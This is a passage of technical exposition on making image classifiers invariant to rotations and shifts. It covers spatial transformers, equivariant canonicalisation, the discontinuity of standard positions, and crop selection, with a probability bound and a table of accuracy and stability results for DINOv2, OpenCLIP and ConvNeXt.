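Spatial transformer networks, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2015, learn to choose the correction applied to each picture. A small network looks at the picture and outputs an angle, a shift and a scale. The software resamples the picture accordingly and passes it to the classifier, and both networks train together on the labels. Exact invariance would require the correction to change by exactly 20° when the picture is turned by a further 20°. Nothing in the design enforces this, because the small network is an ordinary network and can itself respond erratically to rotation. Balunović and colleagues count spatial transformers among the designs with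 only empirical evidence of robustness.

Kaba and colleagues (2023) make the choice consistent by building the small network from equivariant layers. It outputs a transformation h(x) that satisfies h(gx) = g h(x), and the classifier f receives the picture with this transformation undone:

F(x) = f(h(x)⁻¹x).

For a turned picture,

F(gx) = f((g h(x))⁻¹gx) = f(h(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx) = F(x).

The proof holds for any f, including a large pretrained network. As with other equivariant layers, the result is exact on a pixel grid only for transformations that need no interpolation.

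A more recent approach uses a large pretrained model instead of a specially trained orientation network. The software rotates the picture to several angles, uses the model to score how familiar each version looks, and classifies the version with the highest score. With quarter turns, all four orientations of a picture produce the same four candidates, so the software selects the same one unless there is a tie. The answer is then invariant even if the scores are unreliable, although unreliable scores may consistently select an upside-down version and lower the accuracy. At other angles, the candidates no longer match exactly. For example, if the search uses steps of 10° and the picture is tilted by 4°, no candidate is exactly upright.

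### Why the standard position can jump

Dym and colleagues (2024) proved that for some common groups, no canonicalisation can be continuous. For certain images, an arbitrarily small change must make the standard version change abruptly.

A 2 × 2 pixel picture and the group of half turns are enough to show why. The picture starts with a white pixel at the top left, a black one at the bottom right and grey in the other two corners. The white gradually moves to the top right and then to the bottom right, while the black stays diagonally opposite. The final picture is the first one after half a turn, so both must have the same standard version.

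At each step, the rule can either keep the picture or turn it. If it keeps the first picture, it must turn the last one, so it has to switch somewhere in between. Along the way, the Euclidean distance between the picture and its half-turned copy is always at least 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so the standard version jumps at the switch.

Near such a switch, a tiny pixel perturbation determines which of two very different pictures the classifier receives, so it changes the answer if the classifier labels them differently. Exact invariance to rotation can thus create a new weakness to pixel perturbations. Dym and colleagues propose averaging over several positions, with weights that change gradually, but this requires running the classifier more than once.

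### Choosing the same crop after a shift

Shifman and Weiss apply a similar idea to realistic shifts, which had changed the output of even very large pretrained models. Their method scores every possible crop of a given size with a fixed rule and classifies only the highest-scoring one. If the picture shifts by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, each moved by one pixel. The network therefore receives exactly the same pixels unless the selected crop has left the frame or a new crop at the border scores higher.

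Suppose the picture is n pixels wide and the crops are k pixels wide, which gives m = n − k + 1 positions in each direction. Across all shifts of up to Δ pixels, (m + 2Δ)² different crops can appear, and (m − 2Δ)² of them are present every time. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be any of them, the choice survives every shift with a probability of at least

((m − 2Δ)/(m + 2Δ))².

For a 224-pixel picture, 140-pixel crops and one-pixel shifts, this is (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, it falls to 42%. The theorem gives an average over pictures but doesn't certify any single one, because a photograph doesn't show what new content a shift will bring in. Real scores also meet the "equally likely" condition only approximately.

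The table shows results with a rule that looks for bright blobs. "Neighbour" again means the most similar of 1,300 pictures in the same class.

| Network | Accuracy | Neighbour kept, worst 1-pixel shift | Label kept, worst 1-pixel shift | Label kept, worst shift at 9 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| DINOv2, crop selection | 82.4% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 89.5% |
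| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 57.0% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| OpenCLIP, crop selection | 65.8% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 83.2% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 65.6% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| ConvNeXt, large, crop selection | 78.9% | 95.0% | 98.5% | 87.4% |

The rule doesn't have to find the object, since one based on a fixed random pattern worked about as well and lowered the accuracy of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP by only about 1.5 points. Most of the loss comes from discarding the area outside the crop. It varies by network, and the large ConvNeXt lost about five points under either rule. Larger crops keep more of the picture but weaken the guarantee. With 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel picture, Shifman and Weiss would expect no loss of accuracy, but the formula then guarantees only 78% for one-pixel shifts.

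For cyclic shifts, the method can include crops that wrap around the border. Every shifted copy then has the same set of crops, so the prediction never changes, and DINOv2 still scores 83.9%. Both versions handle only whole-pixel shifts. Shifman and Weiss suggest handling fractional shifts by enlarging the picture before choosing a crop, but they have not tested this.
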